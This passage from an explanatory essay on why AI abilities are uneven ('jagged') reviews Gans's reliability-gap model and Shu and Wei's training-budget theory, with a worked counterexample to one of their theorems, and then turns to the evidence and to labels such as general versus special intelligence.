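A user who can see the expected error for each task does better than one who can't, because they can use the AI only where it is reliable. Exactly at the threshold, the user who can't see these errors gains nothing on average, while by Gans's formulas the user who can gets about a third of the value of a flawless tool. In practice, people have to learn from experience where a system is reliable, and Gans shows that this can be slow when tasks vary in many ways.

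In this model, scale makes errors smaller but doesn't remove the unevenness, because the relative differences between gaps stay the same. Doubling the number of supports under the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the distance.

That result depends on new knowledge arriving at random. A developer who found and filled the longest gaps first would make coverage more even, which Gans treats as a separate kind of improvement. The model also includes no comparison with people, so it explains patchy reliability better than it explains why the weak spots so often include tasks people find easy.

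### Training as a limited budget

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, look for the cause inside training. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce its errors. A step may improve mathematics a lot and visual counting hardly at all. Provided that no ability gets worse, an ability's "energy share" in a step is

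E = improvement in this ability / total improvement in all abilities

Shu and Wei define jaggedness as the variance across abilities in total gain during training. Unlike the index of Morris and colleagues, this measure compares the gains with each other, not with human performance. A model that improved equally at everything would have zero jaggedness even if it started and ended far below people at one task.

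The budget B is the total distance that the weights move during training. Each step's distance is divided between the abilities according to their energy shares, so an ability's part of the budget, W, is the sum of what it gets from all the steps. The trade-off theorem states that, apart from errors that are small when the steps are small,

total gain of all abilities ≤ β × B

gain of each ability ≥ α × W

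If one ability takes more of a fixed budget, less is left for the others, so the minimum gains the theorem guarantees them must fall on average.

The theorem's key assumption is "bounded sensitivity", which requires each unit of budget to produce between α and β units of improvement. If α and β are almost equal, the total gain is almost fixed, so a larger gain in one ability leaves less for the others. If they are far apart, the theorem constrains actual gains much less, because it limits only the guaranteed minimum.

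For example, suppose that α is 1, β is 4 and the budget is 10 units. Mathematics gets 8 units and gains one point from each, while vision gets 2 units and gains four points from each. Both abilities gain 8 points, so jaggedness is zero even though mathematics got four-fifths of the budget. This is also a counterexample to another of Shu and Wei's theorems, that an unevenly split budget guarantees a minimum amount of jaggedness, which would be 9 here. The theorem is valid in general only if α and β are equal.

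Shu and Wei accept that abilities can share components, so that training one also improves another. The transfer experiments suggest that this happens between mathematics and other reasoning. Their account is most convincing for abilities that barely affect performance on the training goal. If a model can predict nearly all of its training text without counting objects in pictures, training does little to directly improve its counting.

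### What has been tested

Bhatia's experiment is the clearest test of the data explanation, because he knew what the model had trained on and could measure its accuracy at each level of difficulty. The comparisons of training methods directly test transfer, at least for smaller models.

The two formal models have much less support. Gans's account fits the finding by Kelly and colleagues that high average scores can hide families of questions on which a model is unreliable, but many other explanations would fit it too. A direct test would measure the reliability of a series of models on the same wide range of tasks, then check whether the relative differences between tasks stayed constant as the models improved.

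Shu and Wei make five predictions but test none of them. They expect uneven energy shares early in training to predict uneven abilities later, and they expect that making a model larger won't fix this if its training goal stays narrow. Adding goals for neglected abilities should revive them, while penalising concentration should even out abilities but may weaken the strongest ones. Balancing should also be easier when abilities help each other. Developers often improve a weak skill by training on it, which fits the prediction about added goals, but a real test would also have to measure the energy shares.

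Under both models, scale alone leaves abilities uneven. The rapid gains on the ARC puzzles are consistent with this, since developers also changed the training data and how they ran the AI models.

### From causes to labels

If AI's strengths come only from practice on checkable tasks, its abilities are special in the ordinary sense, however many tasks it has practised. Emmert-Streib uses "artificial special intelligence" slightly differently, for AI limited to text rather than to tasks with checkable answers. If practice also improves AI's performance on tasks it wasn't trained for, that supports calling it general. The evidence so far is mixed, with clear transfer between kinds of reasoning and weaker transfer to other abilities.

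The cause of uneven ability matters more for some definitions than for others. A system that had practised every job separately could meet OpenAI's definition, which is about work, but might fail Chollet's, which is about efficient learning.

The causes also affect how long a label stays accurate. If a weakness comes from missing practice, it may disappear as soon as a developer supplies the practice. Reed thinks this will be slow for most work, because the necessary data will exist only once AI is doing the work in the real economy. Anthropic suggests that even judgement about research may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires. But a system that needed a week of engineering to gain each ability could eventually do most existing jobs and still need another week for every new one.
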